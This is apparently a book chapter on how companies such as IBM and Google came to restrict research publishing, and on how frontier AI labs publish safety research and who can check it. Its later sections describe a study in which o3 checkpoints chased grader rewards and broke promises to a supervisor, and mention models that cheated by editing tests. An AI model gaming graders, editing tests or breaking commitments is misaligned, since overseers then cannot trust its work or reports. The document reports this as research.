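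IBM kept its research division but changed what it rewarded. From 1989 its scientists had to earn between a quarter and a half of their performance points through patents. In the mid-1990s its chief executive, Louis Gerstner, directed research towards commercial uses. Between 1992 and 2006, the number of papers IBM's scientists published fell from 1,212 to 602 a year, while its patents rose from 853 to 3,626. Ralph Gomory, a former director of research, told Arora and colleagues that IBM had played down its invention of the scanning tunneling microscope, which won a Nobel Prize in 1986, to investors because it feared its share price would drop. If Gomory is right, IBM's managers believed that investors saw basic research as a sign of waste, which would make *B* negative for one important audience.

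### The position of frontier AI labs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind most resemble the company in the table's last column. Their findings are very valuable to them, and their closest rivals sell similar products to the same customers. A rival with enough computers can try a published training method in its next model. The inequality suggests that these labs will do plenty of research but publish less and less of whatever makes models better, and Google has indeed tightened its rules on publishing.

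Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj argue in *Old Moats for New Models* that patents and secrecy are unlikely to keep new companies out of generative AI for long. They still expect a few firms to dominate, because those firms control other things a competitor needs, such as computing power and private data. If so, a lab that publishes its research loses much less to small start-ups than to the two or three companies that follow its papers and can afford to act on them.

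A company can be more open when it earns its money from something other than its research. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that a technology giant such as Meta, whose income comes from advertising, might release its models freely to attract scarce staff, improve its other products or influence the industry's standards. They doubt that Meta would keep doing so under competitive pressure. AT&T, which earned its income from telephone service, also licensed the transistor liberally, but it was under pressure from the 1949 lawsuit. Watzinger and colleagues credit that lawsuit with speeding the transistor's spread.

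The labs also have investors to satisfy. Google DeepMind belongs to a listed company, OpenAI has raised large sums from outside investors, and Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, Euronews reported. In 1960, investors held shares on the New York Stock Exchange for about eight years on average. By 2010, the average for American exchanges was about four months. Whether shorter holding periods make managers neglect long-term research is disputed, and Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi call the evidence "hardly conclusive". Stock market investors have paid high prices for technology companies whose profits were expected far in the future. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which gives them some room to pay for research that loses money, but doesn't reduce the cost of that research or the competition from rivals.

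### Does safety research escape the problem?

Safety research can differ from other company research because a lab may gain when its rivals use it, in which case *S* in the inequality becomes negative. If a competitor's model caused a serious accident, customers might lose trust in every lab's products, and governments might restrict them all. A lab that publishes a way to prevent such accidents therefore protects itself as well. It may also gain if regulators adopt its test as a standard, since its own models were built with that test in mind.

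Suppose a safety project costs $80 million. The lab gains $40 million from using the result, $20 million from publishing it, and another $30 million if publication makes its rivals safer. The lab would then make $10 million if it published the work and lose $40 million if it kept the work secret, so it should do the project only if it will publish.

This applies to only some safety research. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began partly as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more pleasant to use. A rival who copies such a method becomes a stronger competitor, so *S* is positive again. Azoulay and colleagues list safety and governance procedures, along with computing power and data, among the assets that could help leading firms stay ahead. A bank choosing between two models may well pay more for the one that is less likely to leak its customers' details,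 and the lab that sells it has little reason to explain how it reduced that risk. Labs will therefore probably share tests, warnings and general arguments more freely than techniques that make a model more reliable. A warning about a lab's own product is an exception, because publishing it can reduce sales even if no rival uses it.

A lab that would gladly publish may still prefer that another lab do the work. In the example, the lab earns $10 million if it pays for the project. If a rival pays for it and publishes the result, the lab gains $70 million from using the result and from a safer industry, without paying anything. The rival has the same incentives. Each lab would rather do the research than see it left undone, but gains far more if the other does it. If both wait for the other, the research doesn't get done.

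## How did Google Brain's openness begin and end?

Google Brain published its research freely for about a decade, and competitors used it without paying. Google could afford this while it earned its money from search advertising and no other AI company threatened that income. From 2020 its managers took more control over what AI researchers published, at first mainly to protect the company's reputation and later its products.

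### Why Google gave research away

Jeff Dean co-founded Google Brain in 2011, according to Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* (2026). He and Sanjay Ghemawat had already built much of the infrastructure behind Google's services. In 2004 they published a paper on one part of it, MapReduce, a method for splitting a large calculation among thousands of computers, but they did not release the code. Outside programmers wrote their own version, Hadoop, which much of the industry adopted.

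Brain's first famous result came in 2012. Quoc Le and his colleagues trained a neural network on ten million unlabelled still images from YouTube videos, and one unit in the network learned to respond strongly to cats' faces. The training took three days on 1,000 computers, more than most universities could have supplied.

Google lost little when rivals read such papers, because a competitor that learned about image recognition still had no search engine to match Google's. Publishing also helped Google a good deal with recruitment. Few people knew how to train large neural networks, and most were academics who expected to publish. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the leading experts, joined Google part-time in 2013 and kept his post at the University of Toronto.

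In 2015, Google also released the code for TensorFlow, its software for building neural networks. Students learned with it, so some new recruits already knew how to use it, and Google could rent students the computers to run it on.

Brain's authority therefore came partly from checks that outsiders had made. A student who rebuilt one of its models and got the published score had better evidence for the result than the company's name. The laboratory's standing carried over into other subjects, including safety, where Brain's staff helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. But outsiders could never check everything. Google trained some of its image models on JFT-300M, a private collection of 300 million pictures, so nobody elsewhere could repeat those experiments exactly.

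### The Transformer

In June 2017 eight researchers working at Google released *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the Transformer. Most translation programs at the time read a sentence one word at a time and updated a running summary as they went, so they could not start on the tenth word until they had finished the ninth. The Transformer compares all the words with each other at once.

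It does this with a calculation called attention. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, known as the query, the key and the value. To update a word, it multiplies that word's query by the key of every word in the sentence, number by number, and adds up the products. This gives each word a score, which the network divides by the square root of the key's length to keep it from growing too large. A formula called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the word's new representation is the weighted sum of all the values. In matrix form, with *d* for the length of a key:

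Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

Take the word "it" in "The chip failed because it overheated", and suppose that only three other words matter. With made-up scores, the weights are:

| Word | Score | *e* to the power of the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| chip | 2 | 7.39 | 67% |
| failed | 1 | 2.72 | 24% |
| because | 0 | 1.00 | 9% |

The new representation of "it" comes mostly from "chip", the word it refers to. The network learns during training which queries and keys produce useful scores.

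A passage of 1,000 words needs a million comparisons in each such calculation, but graphics processors can do many at once. The larger model trained in three and a half days on eight processors. It beat the best previous score for English-to-German translation by more than two points on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with human translations. Google also released code for it, so a small group with modest equipment could test the claim.

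OpenAI built on the Transformer within a year. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2018) describes OpenAI's first GPT (generative pre-trained Transformer), which learned to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books. Ilya Sutskever, one of the paper's four authors, had worked at Google Brain before he co-founded OpenAI, so Google's rivals were hiring its researchers as well as using its published work.

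Google also used the Transformer, running a model based on it, called BERT, in its search engine from 2019. But it was slower to sell a chatbot. In January 2020 Brain's researchers published a paper on Meena, a chatbot built on a version of the Transformer, and Google did not release Meena to the public. AT&T had likewise shelved Hickman's answering machine, but it could keep competitors' machines off its lines, while Google could not stop OpenAI from releasing ChatGPT in November 2022.

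Publishing "Attention Is All You Need" seems in hindsight to have greatly helped Google's rivals at Google's expense, but secrecy might only have delayed them. The academic researchers Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had introduced an earlier form of attention in 2014. Google's team built on their published work, and others could have taken the same step.

### A paper on the risks of language models

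In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a Google team that studied the ethics of AI. Gebru was known for a 2018 study with Joy Buolamwini, which found that commercial programs for identifying sex from photographs made far more mistakes with dark-skinned women than with light-skinned men. Gebru, Mitchell and other Google staff worked with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, to write a paper about large language models.

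*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that companies were training language models on more text than anyone could examine. Text from the internet overrepresents the people who post most, so a model may reproduce their prejudices. Training also uses a great deal of energy, and the people harmed by climate change may benefit little from the models. Because the models write fluently, readers may assume the models understand what they write.

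Google told its employees to withdraw the paper or take their names off it. Gebru asked who had reviewed it and what they had objected to, and wrote that she would agree on a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions. On 2 December 2020 the company ended her employment immediately. It said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said Google had fired her.

Dean, who by then ran Google's AI research, gave the company's reasons in an email to staff. He wrote that the paper had reached internal review a day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and reducing their bias. Colleagues replied that Google often approved papers at short notice. Thousands of Google employees and outside researchers signed a letter of protest.

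Dean's scientific objection had some merit. The paper cites an estimate by Emma Strubell and her colleagues at the University of Massachusetts that Google's computer search for a better Transformer design had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), which Dean co-wrote, calculated that the search had emitted 3.2 tonnes, about 88 times less. Strubell's group had assumed ordinary hardware and an average data centre, and had misunderstood how the search worked.

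But outsiders had made that mistake because Google had not published the energy figures. The company corrected it properly in 2021, by releasing its numbers in a paper that anyone could criticize. It could have done the same in 2020 and let Gebru's paper appear. The error affected only one of the arguments in Gebru's paper, which passed peer review at an academic conference.

Three weeks after Gebru left, the Reuters investigation *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (Dave and Dastin, 2020) reported that Google's control over its research extended beyond her case. Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics", which employees said had begun that June. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. A draft paper on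 recommendation systems, which choose what people see online, had warned that they could promote disinformation and unfair results. The final version instead said they could promote accurate information and fairness, and it did not credit the Google researchers who had worked on it.

Dean acknowledged that too many checks could become cumbersome and said Google was improving its review process. A company has legitimate reasons to review papers on such subjects. A study of faces, for instance, may expose private data. But a public relations department has no special ability to find scientific errors, and readers of the published paper on recommendation systems could not tell that its warning had changed.

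In February 2021 Google also fired Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. A year later, a Google committee refused to publish an unfavourable study of AI chip placement, which led to Satrajit Chatterjee's dismissal. Google gave a reason each time, but outsiders could not examine the evidence.

### Products before papers

ChatGPT made publishing research a greater competitive risk for Google. At a meeting in February 2023, Dean told the research division that it would share papers only after the company had turned the work into products, according to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world — until ChatGPT caught up* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2023), in The Washington Post. He said that OpenAI's staff had kept up with the field by reading Google's papers. The newspaper relied on people who knew about the meeting, because Google had not announced the rule.

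The motive differed from the one in 2020, when a paper on the harms of language models could embarrass Google. Now a paper on a better way to train them could lose the company customers. In the earlier inequality, *S* had grown from a minor expense into a threat to Google's main business. By waiting to publish until a product was on sale, Google could use an idea first and still get some of the credit for it.

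Two months after that meeting, Google merged Brain with DeepMind. Google said publicly that the new unit would build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly", and listed the Transformer among the two laboratories' shared achievements. Fortune (2023) reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had also stopped listing DeepMind under "Other Bets", its category for investments with less immediate impact, and now counted it as a corporate cost because its technology was going into other parts of the business.

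After the laboratories merged, their researchers continued to work on separate continents, which complicated decisions and frustrated staff in both places, people familiar with the matter said in The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products* relays a June 2024 investigation by Bloomberg Businessweek, which interviewed about two dozen employees and found similar frustration.

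Google had become selective about what it released, but it still released a good deal. In 2024, for example, it introduced Gemma, a family of small language models that anyone could download and modify.

### The six-month embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to persuade more colleagues before publishing. The researchers said the company was reluctant to release work that competitors could exploit or that made its Gemini models look bad beside others. The company reportedly stopped one paper that described weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT.

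Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing AI research and that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company told the newspaper that Google DeepMind did not block papers about security weaknesses and routinely published them under a responsible disclosure policy, which has researchers warn the affected company before telling the public.

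All seven sources were anonymous, and people whose papers have stalled may describe the rules more harshly than others would. But their account fits what Dean had reportedly told staff two years earlier, and the company did not deny in its answer that the rules had changed. Their account is also consistent with a slower, stricter process that still lets hundreds of papers through.

A six-month embargo does less damage than a refusal to publish, because the finding eventually reaches the public. Patent trouble delayed Hamming's paper for about eighteen months and did his code no lasting harm. Six months matters more in AI, where a company may release several models in that time. But reluctance to publish unfavourable results can delay a finding indefinitely, because an author who is asked by a manager to reconsider a paper may move to another project and never return to it.

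Delaying publication of a security flaw can be sensible, because it gives the developer time to repair the model before attackers learn about the flaw. The delay serves safety rather than sales if the company repairs the flaw and then publishes.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs Iris.ai, a Norwegian start-up that builds AI tools for science, called the change "the end of an era of openness and collaboration" in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). She found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. Start-ups like hers benefit from free research, so she had a stake in the change, but AlphaFold was already becoming less open.

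### The end of the AlphaFold team

AlphaFold came from DeepMind, not Brain, but by 2026 it was subject to the same company's priorities. DeepMind began work on it in 2018. In 2020 the second version dominated CASP, a blind test in which programs predict protein structures that scientists have measured but not yet released. DeepMind published the code in 2021 and, with a European research institute, set up a free database that grew to more than 200 million predictions.

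With AlphaFold 3, by contrast, DeepMind withheld the code when *Nature* published the paper in May 2024. It offered a website that limited daily predictions and restricted the study of possible drugs. Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company, was using the technology commercially. Hundreds of scientists protested, and DeepMind released the code that November for non-commercial use. By then, several outside groups had built similar programs from the paper alone.

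On 29 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had disbanded the AlphaFold team. 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, gives the details. Most of the original paper's authors had moved to other teams during the previous year, and nearly a quarter of those employed full-time by DeepMind had left the company. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, had first moved to a group trying to improve Google's AI coding, and in June he announced that he was going to Anthropic.

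Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's AI for science work, said that for nine years the company's strategy had been to organize each project around one great scientific problem. He said it now wanted instead to build systems based on Gemini that could help scientists with many problems and automate parts of their work. DeepMind said the moves reflected its evolving scientific priorities and that it was proud of AlphaFold. 字母榜's *哈萨比斯过河拆桥？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, argues that other technology companies, including ByteDance, are making similar changes as AI research takes more money and computing power.

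The headline of Moon (2026), *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*, exaggerated, because the database and the prediction website remained available. In *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, Randolph reported for Scientific American that scientists were not alarmed. John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, was not surprised that DeepMind had moved on, since it had picked a problem with a clear test of success. From the company's point of view, he said, "they did it." A DeepMind spokesperson told the magazine that many of the staff had moved more than a year before.

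Moult and the other scientists have no obvious reason to defend Google, and outside groups had already reproduced and extended much of the work. The calm reaction shows that biologists no longer depended on DeepMind's old team for what it had already achieved. But they still can't reliably predict the ways many proteins change shape as they function or how other molecules will bind to them. Moult said there was "a whole string of these problems" left. The old team might have worked on them, and the reaction can't show what the team would have found.

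AlphaFold had two advantages that many ideas lack. Biologists could compare its predictions with measured structures without DeepMind's help, and they had the code, the predictions or a detailed paper before the team broke up.

### The reorganization of August 2026

A week after the news about AlphaFold, Google announced in memos posted as *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Demis Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. Reuters confirmed that he would become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, with few direct reports. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations as senior vice president. Dean left Google after 27 years to start a company called Discovery Loop, and Ghemawat, Le and Oriol Vinyals left with him.

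Google was under commercial pressure. Reuters reported in *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026) that the company's newest flagship model had missed a planned June release and that co-founder Sergey Brin had urged important AI staff to go "all in" on Gemini. People who had worked with Hassabis told Reuters that he often put science ahead of making money for Google, though his allies there denied that he neglected the business. Senior managers in Google's cloud division, which sells AI to companies, welcomed his successor.

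In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said that the laboratory was losing some of its independence because it no longer had its own chief executive. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that some employees shared this view. A Google spokesperson told Nolan that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and its research autonomy. We can't tell who is right from an organization chart, and it is too early to judge from DeepMind's papers, because its staff will have begun many of them under Hassabis.

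Dean had defended the decision on Gebru's paper and reportedly told researchers to hold back their papers. But he told The New York Times in an interview that working outside a public company gave his team room to make decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, but it isn't entirely separate from Google, because Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply its computing.

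Later that month The Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. According to Drecksler's *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), the newspaper had seen the internal email announcing the change. The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the move to early September.

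Staff told managers that they would lose independence and know less about what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. The company answered that its responsibility teams could better shape safety across its models and products if they were closer together.

There is a reasonable case for separating testers from developers, because developers want to release their model on time. But the testers' new managers are responsible for Google's relations with governments, and may have their own reasons to dislike a worrying result. In 2024, Google had moved Responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to *Building for our AI future*. The staff who objected in 2026 may not have been the people who moved in 2024, but they gave much the same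 reason for their objection.

### Lasting ideas and temporary policies

The Transformer has lasted because thousands of engineers outside Google know how to build one. The design remained available after Google closed Brain and the inventors left, and Google's own models still use it. AlphaFold's predictions likewise remain useful to biologists after the team's break-up. Both examples are favourable, however, because Google had already published the work in a usable form.

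Work that someone has to repeat is easier to disrupt. The responsibility team's tests provide information about a new Gemini model only if people with access to that model run them. Universities could keep using a published test for decades even if Google's own staff lost the access they needed to run it before a release.

Google's ideas outlasted its openness, because managers could change the policy whenever they wanted. Google first restricted the publication of unwelcome results in 2020, while it was still releasing large amounts of software and many technical papers. It began to limit the publication of commercially useful findings about three years later.

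Employees still had some freedom to speak. In 2026 the DeepMind scientist Andreas Kirsch publicly called the restrictions in Google's new Pentagon contract "meaningless weasel words", according to Nolan. But he didn't need to disclose Google's data or get a manager's approval for a paper to make that criticism. His colleagues' objections to military work also had less protection than they might have expected. Google had promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, but it removed that promise from its published principles in February 2025.

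## How do frontier AI labs publish safety research, and who can check it?

Google Brain presented the Transformer at an academic conference and released code that outsiders could run. Frontier AI labs still send some papers to conferences, but they publish much of their safety research on their own websites, as anything from a full paper to a few informal paragraphs. Many of the experiments use models that outsiders cannot obtain.

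### The channels and the checking they get

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the calculations inside AI models, publishes articles on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Some are as long and detailed as journal papers, and others are short notes. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team asked readers to treat the notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". The team was still publishing both kinds in summer 2026. Anthropic's alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended, have a separate blog.

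OpenAI describes the posts on its *Alignment Research Blog* as informal updates. One describes a method for finding conversations worth testing, and another, an essay by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, calls for stronger safeguards. The company's main index, *Research*, lists very different documents together. In autumn 2026 it listed a new benchmark of laboratory biology near an addendum to a system card and a post about engineers who use ChatGPT for design work, without showing who had checked any of them.

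The labs also put papers on arXiv, a free public archive. Its moderators reject submissions that are off-topic or plainly unscientific, but they don't review the results. Outside referees review many of these papers later, when they are submitted to conferences, but by then other researchers have often read and cited them. System cards don't go to referees. They sometimes include test results from outside groups, but the company makes the final decision about what to include.

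Informal publication lets a team report a failed experiment or a half-finished idea that a journal would probably reject, and other researchers learn of it months earlier. But a preliminary note can end up as evidence in somebody else's paper, whose readers don't see the request to treat the note as a remark at a meeting.

### What the companies publish

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites, and searched arXiv for papers whose first author worked at one of the three. They then assigned each paper to the research approach it fitted best.

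| Approach | Aim | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even where people struggle to judge | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out what a model's internal calculations mean | 19 |
| Robustness | Prevent failures on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Detect and reduce attempts to gain power | 3 |
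| Honest AI | Make models report their beliefs accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems with guarantees, such as formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create misbehaving models on purpose, to study them | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Manage risks when AI systems interact | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm a misaligned model can do | 0 |

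The largest category includes training on people's ratings, which companies also have a commercial reason to improve. Delaney and colleagues considered reputation and regulation as further incentives. They concluded that model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design would probably remain neglected unless governments, charities or universities supported them.

Delaney and colleagues were too pessimistic about model organisms. In 2025, for example, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and then tested whether auditors could discover it. Outside groups have also built such models, as Delaney and colleagues had hoped.

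Their count excludes unpublished research and anything a company published only as a blog post. A zero in the table could therefore mean that the companies did no such work, that they described it informally or that they kept it secret. Delaney and colleagues also corrected their first version, which had left out relevant papers because of a bug in their code. They have published the code and the list of papers, so a reader who disagrees with a category can recount the papers.

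Peer-reviewed safety research has a rather different focus. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers found by November 2023, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data, which are familiar problems in engineering. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that their method misses much of the work that appears on arXiv, in online forums and from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone who relied on peer review to choose what to read would miss much of what the labs have found about their own models.

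Companies may also be publishing less at conferences. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences and identified those whose acknowledgements thanked a company for funding. These industry-funded papers rose from less than 2 percent of the total around 2015 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12 percent of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of those with none.

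Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that large technology companies may be moving to their own channels because they no longer need conferences to get attention. The data are consistent with this but can't establish it, because they end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a fall of two percentage points could have other causes. The database also lacked NeurIPS, one of the most important AI conferences, so the researchers substituted another. Counting acknowledgements misses papers by company employees who didn't thank their employer for funding.

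### One result, from experiment to publication

The labs train many models by reinforcement learning, with an automated grader scoring their work. The grader is supposed to reward what the developer wants, but a model might instead learn to do whatever scores well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. In one of its examples, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number. A stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

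Six of the paper's eight authors worked at Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI models, and two worked at OpenAI. They wanted to measure reward-seeking, which is difficult because an honest model and one that pursues a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards honesty. To tell the two apart, the researchers had to change what the model believed about its grader. A prompt stating the new belief would have been unreliable, since a capable model may disbelieve it or recognize a test, so they trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, written as though the belief were true.

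They made two copies of each model. The documents for one copy might indicate that the grader prefers single quotation marks in Python code while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. The documents for the other copy reverse the preferences. Python treats both marks alike, so the model has no practical reason to favour either.

The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used single marks. If the first copy used them 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership would produce a negative gap, and one that ignored both would produce a gap near zero. In symbols, with *R* for how often a copy shows the feature *f*, *G* for the grader and *D* for the developer:

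gap = *R*(*G* prefers *f*, *D* prefers the opposite) − *R*(*G* prefers the opposite, *D* prefers *f*)

The conflict between the grader and somebody else is essential because, in early trials, the documents described only one authority's preference and the models inferred that others shared it. A model might then use single marks because it thought users liked them too.

OpenAI supplied four checkpoints, copies of o3 saved at different stages of training. They came from a run meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that customers used. The team trained 36 altered versions of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Across 14 programming tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, while the gaps between other authorities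 changed much less. On two of the four main tests, the growth was small or uncertain.

A second experiment measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then couldn't finish the task without it. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents indicated that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time when they indicated that the grader rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint's figures were 40 and 24 percent.

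The researchers also tested their method on two models that anyone can download, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research, another outside group, had trained a version of each that cheated on programming tasks by editing the tests. As expected, these versions showed more reward-seeking than the originals.

| Model | Behaviour measured | Gap in the grader's favour |
|---|---|---|
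| o3 checkpoints | Breaking a promise | 16 points early in training, 78 points late |
| gpt-oss-120b | Coding style | 33 points in the original, 86 points in the cheating version |
| Kimi K2.5 | Coding style | 2 points in the original, 15 points in the cheating version |

Each honesty percentage comes from about 300 trials, so the margin of error from chance variation between trials is at most about six points either way. That margin doesn't cover variation between training runs, and the paper acknowledges that its evidence about o3 comes from a single run. As a side effect of the documents, both altered copies of the early checkpoint broke their promise much less often than the unaltered one, perhaps because so many documents discussed honesty. The gap between the copies is therefore more informative than either percentage alone.

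The method partly failed one of its own checks. Højmark and colleagues trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to please users, but on three of the four tests the measurement showed it leaning slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to the version's training, which had been less effective than that of the others. They also revised their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a gap of zero on a new model might only mean that the documents had failed.

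### How the result reached readers

On 21 July 2026 Apollo announced the full paper on its site, and OpenAI posted a shorter version on its alignment blog under a different title, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. The paper is also on arXiv. None of these outlets requires peer review. The acknowledgements list nine people for feedback or discussions, including colleagues at Apollo and OpenAI, but readers can't see what they objected to or whether the authors took their advice.

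The only public criticism came afterwards, in comments on a LessWrong version also titled *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. LessWrong is a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. One reader asked whether models would learn to see through invented documents, and an author replied that the method might well stop working on more capable models. Another noticed that the sample transcripts were cherry-picked, as the paper states, and wondered what the others contained. These are sensible questions that a referee might ask, but the first commenter hadn't set out to review the paper, and the second said they had mostly skimmed it.

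The claim is also firmer on Apollo's website than in the paper. Højmark and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning "can increase" reward-seeking. Apollo writes on its *Scheming research* page that production reinforcement learning "increases" it, which generalizes from one training run. A referee would probably have caught this in an abstract, but web pages that promote papers don't go through peer review.

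Something similar happened to a finding the paper took from an Anthropic system card. Anthropic had found activity inside its Claude Fable 5 model that corresponded to awareness of a grader, and had suppressed it. Højmark and colleagues report that this changed the model's behaviour and lowered its scores in training. This is accurate, but the LessWrong reader quoted a further passage from the card, in which Anthropic describes the effects as "primarily superficial", mainly changes in style and presentation. The reader also complained that the section gave few details of the experiments, though Anthropic did disclose there that another method of finding the same activity had failed.

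### What a stranger would need

Safety results differ greatly in how much an outsider must have in order to check them.

| What a stranger needs | Example | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The text | A mathematical proof | Anyone with the training |
| Public data and code | The count of 80 company papers | Anyone with a computer |
| A downloadable model and rented processors | The grader's influence on gpt-oss-120b | Universities and independent groups |
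| Access to a company's released model | A chatbot's answers to a set of test questions | Customers, while the company still offers that version |
| Unreleased models or internal records | The change in o3 during training | The company and anyone it admits |

Hamming's code and the proofs among OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts belong in the first row. Few AI safety results belong there, because most are measurements of how a particular model behaves. Only two of the 80 papers concerned safety by design, the approach most likely to produce proofs.

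Researchers outside Bell Labs could check Bardeen and Brattain's transistor measurements in their own laboratories, because germanium, the material in the first transistors, behaves the same way everywhere. But outsiders could not reproduce OpenAI's o3 checkpoints with any amount of money, because only OpenAI has the data, the graders and the training records.

Outsiders can still test the general claim that reinforcement learning makes models more inclined to please their graders. They could train a different model, save copies at several stages of training and apply the published method. If the gap grew again, that would be good evidence for the general claim and some evidence for the o3 result. If it didn't, OpenAI could fairly reply that the models had been trained differently. Physicists who failed to reproduce Schön's results faced the same difficulty.

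Complete records would help people check the research even without access to the model, just as Schön's published graphs were enough to expose him. Someone with every transcript from the honesty test could look for wrongly counted answers or signs that the model had misunderstood the task.

In practice, computing power limits many checks. The honesty experiment on o3 required OpenAI to retrain the entire model. The researchers altered gpt-oss-120b by training only a small set of added parameters, which takes far less computing power. A university group could afford to do this on a few models, but could not afford to study every stage of a frontier model's training.

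Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that universities should judge the quality of research and track where claims come from and whether anyone can reproduce them, rather than try to compete with companies at the frontier. That would suit results in the first three rows of the table. For the last row, a university can usefully record that nobody has checked a claim, but it can't check the claim unless a company gives it access.

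### Whether papers supply the materials

AI papers in general have become much more open. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to read 56,800 papers published at five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024 for *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*. Among the roughly 92 percent that reported experiments, the share that offered code and used openly available data rose from 11 to 64 percent.

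From these figures Coakley and colleagues estimate that the share of papers an independent team could reproduce rose from 28 to 64 percent. They didn't repeat any experiments. They relied on an earlier study whose authors had reproduced 86 percent of papers with open code and data, and 33 percent of those with open data only. In 2024, 64 percent of papers were in the first group and 27 percent in the second, so the estimate is

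0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.64.

However, the 86 percent figure is six papers out of seven. With so few attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 49 to 97 percent. The improvement in sharing is well established, but the estimate of its effect on reproducibility is rough.

Company researchers no longer seem to share less than academics. Coakley and colleagues checked each paper for seven things, including code, data and a description of the hardware, and compared the two groups at every conference in every year. Papers with at least one industry author did better in 200 of the 378 comparisons and papers by academics alone in 177, with one tie. The difference could be due to chance. Academics led until 2017, and industry has led since 2018.

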